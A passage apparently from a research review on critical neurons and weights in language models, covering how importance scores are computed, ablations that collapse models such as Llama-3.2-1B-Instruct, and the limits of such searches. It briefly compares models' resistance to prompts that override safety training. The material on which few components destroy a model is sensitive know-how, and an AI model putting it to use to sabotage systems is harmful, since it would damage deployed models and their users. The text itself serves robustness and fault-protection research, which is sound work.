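A component's activation and gradient change with the input, so an importance score computed on clean inputs may not apply to perturbed ones. Suppose a ReLU neuron is inactive on every clean input. Its activation and gradient scores are zero, and removing it has no effect on those inputs. If an adversarial input raises its activation to 5 and this causes a wrong answer, removing the neuron would improve the output, even though it ranked lowest on clean inputs.

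Some critical components stay the same across ordinary inputs. Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B under 16 input conditions, including several types of text and five languages. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest activations on all 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. LLaVA's critical neurons were the same for all ten object categories. In InstructBLIP, however, the number of MLP outputs needed to cause a collapse ranged from 1,000 for cars to 14,400 for trains.

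None of these comparisons used adversarial inputs. Two also tested only whether the search selected the same components, which doesn't show that removing them does equal damage on each kind of input. A direct test would score and ablate the components on both clean and attacked versions of the same inputs, then compare the rankings by score and by measured effect.

The relevance scores that Soroush and colleagues use depend on the input data, because the formula for relevance contains the activations, which differ from input to input. Good protection on one dataset may therefore not carry over to another. Soroush and colleagues criticise other importance scores for being sensitive to changes in the input data, and say protection needs a method that doesn't depend on the data.

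Resistance to ablation is also different from resistance to adversarial inputs. Lu and colleagues point out that InstructBLIP withstands prompts designed to override its safety training better than LLaVA does, but comparing two models can't establish that the two kinds of resistance are connected.

### What a successful or failed search proves

If removing a set of components destroys the model, then a damaging set exists, however crude the score used to find it. The smallest damaging set is also no larger than the one found. For example, masking four neurons is enough to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct collapse, so its smallest damaging set has at most four neurons.

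A failed search for critical components does not guarantee that a model has none. Removing the two largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct left its perplexity unchanged, but masking 11 neurons found by Qin and colleagues raised it from 12.4 to 401. Masking a neuron removes more than a single weight, so the two results are compatible.

The figures for InstructBLIP may also reflect a poor ranking of neurons more than a robust model. Its language model, Vicuna-7B, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, which collapses when a single weight is disabled. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning didn't move these "super weights" in the two other models they checked. InstructBLIP may therefore have a critical set far smaller than the 1,000 or more neurons that Lu and colleagues masked, though they didn't test this.

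Proving that no smaller set exists requires testing all the smaller sets. The MLP layers of Llama-3.2-1B have 32,768 output coordinates. Masking each one separately takes 32,768 runs per input, which is feasible and would show how the four critical neurons rank by individual effect. Testing every pair takes 537 million runs, and testing every set of three takes 5.9 trillion. These tests would cover only removal, and changing a value could do damage that removing it doesn't.

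Screening helps engineers find vulnerable components to protect and choose which components to test under realistic faults. After protecting a set, they should search again with those components held intact, preferably using a different score, because the first search may have stopped before reaching another set that causes damage when disabled.
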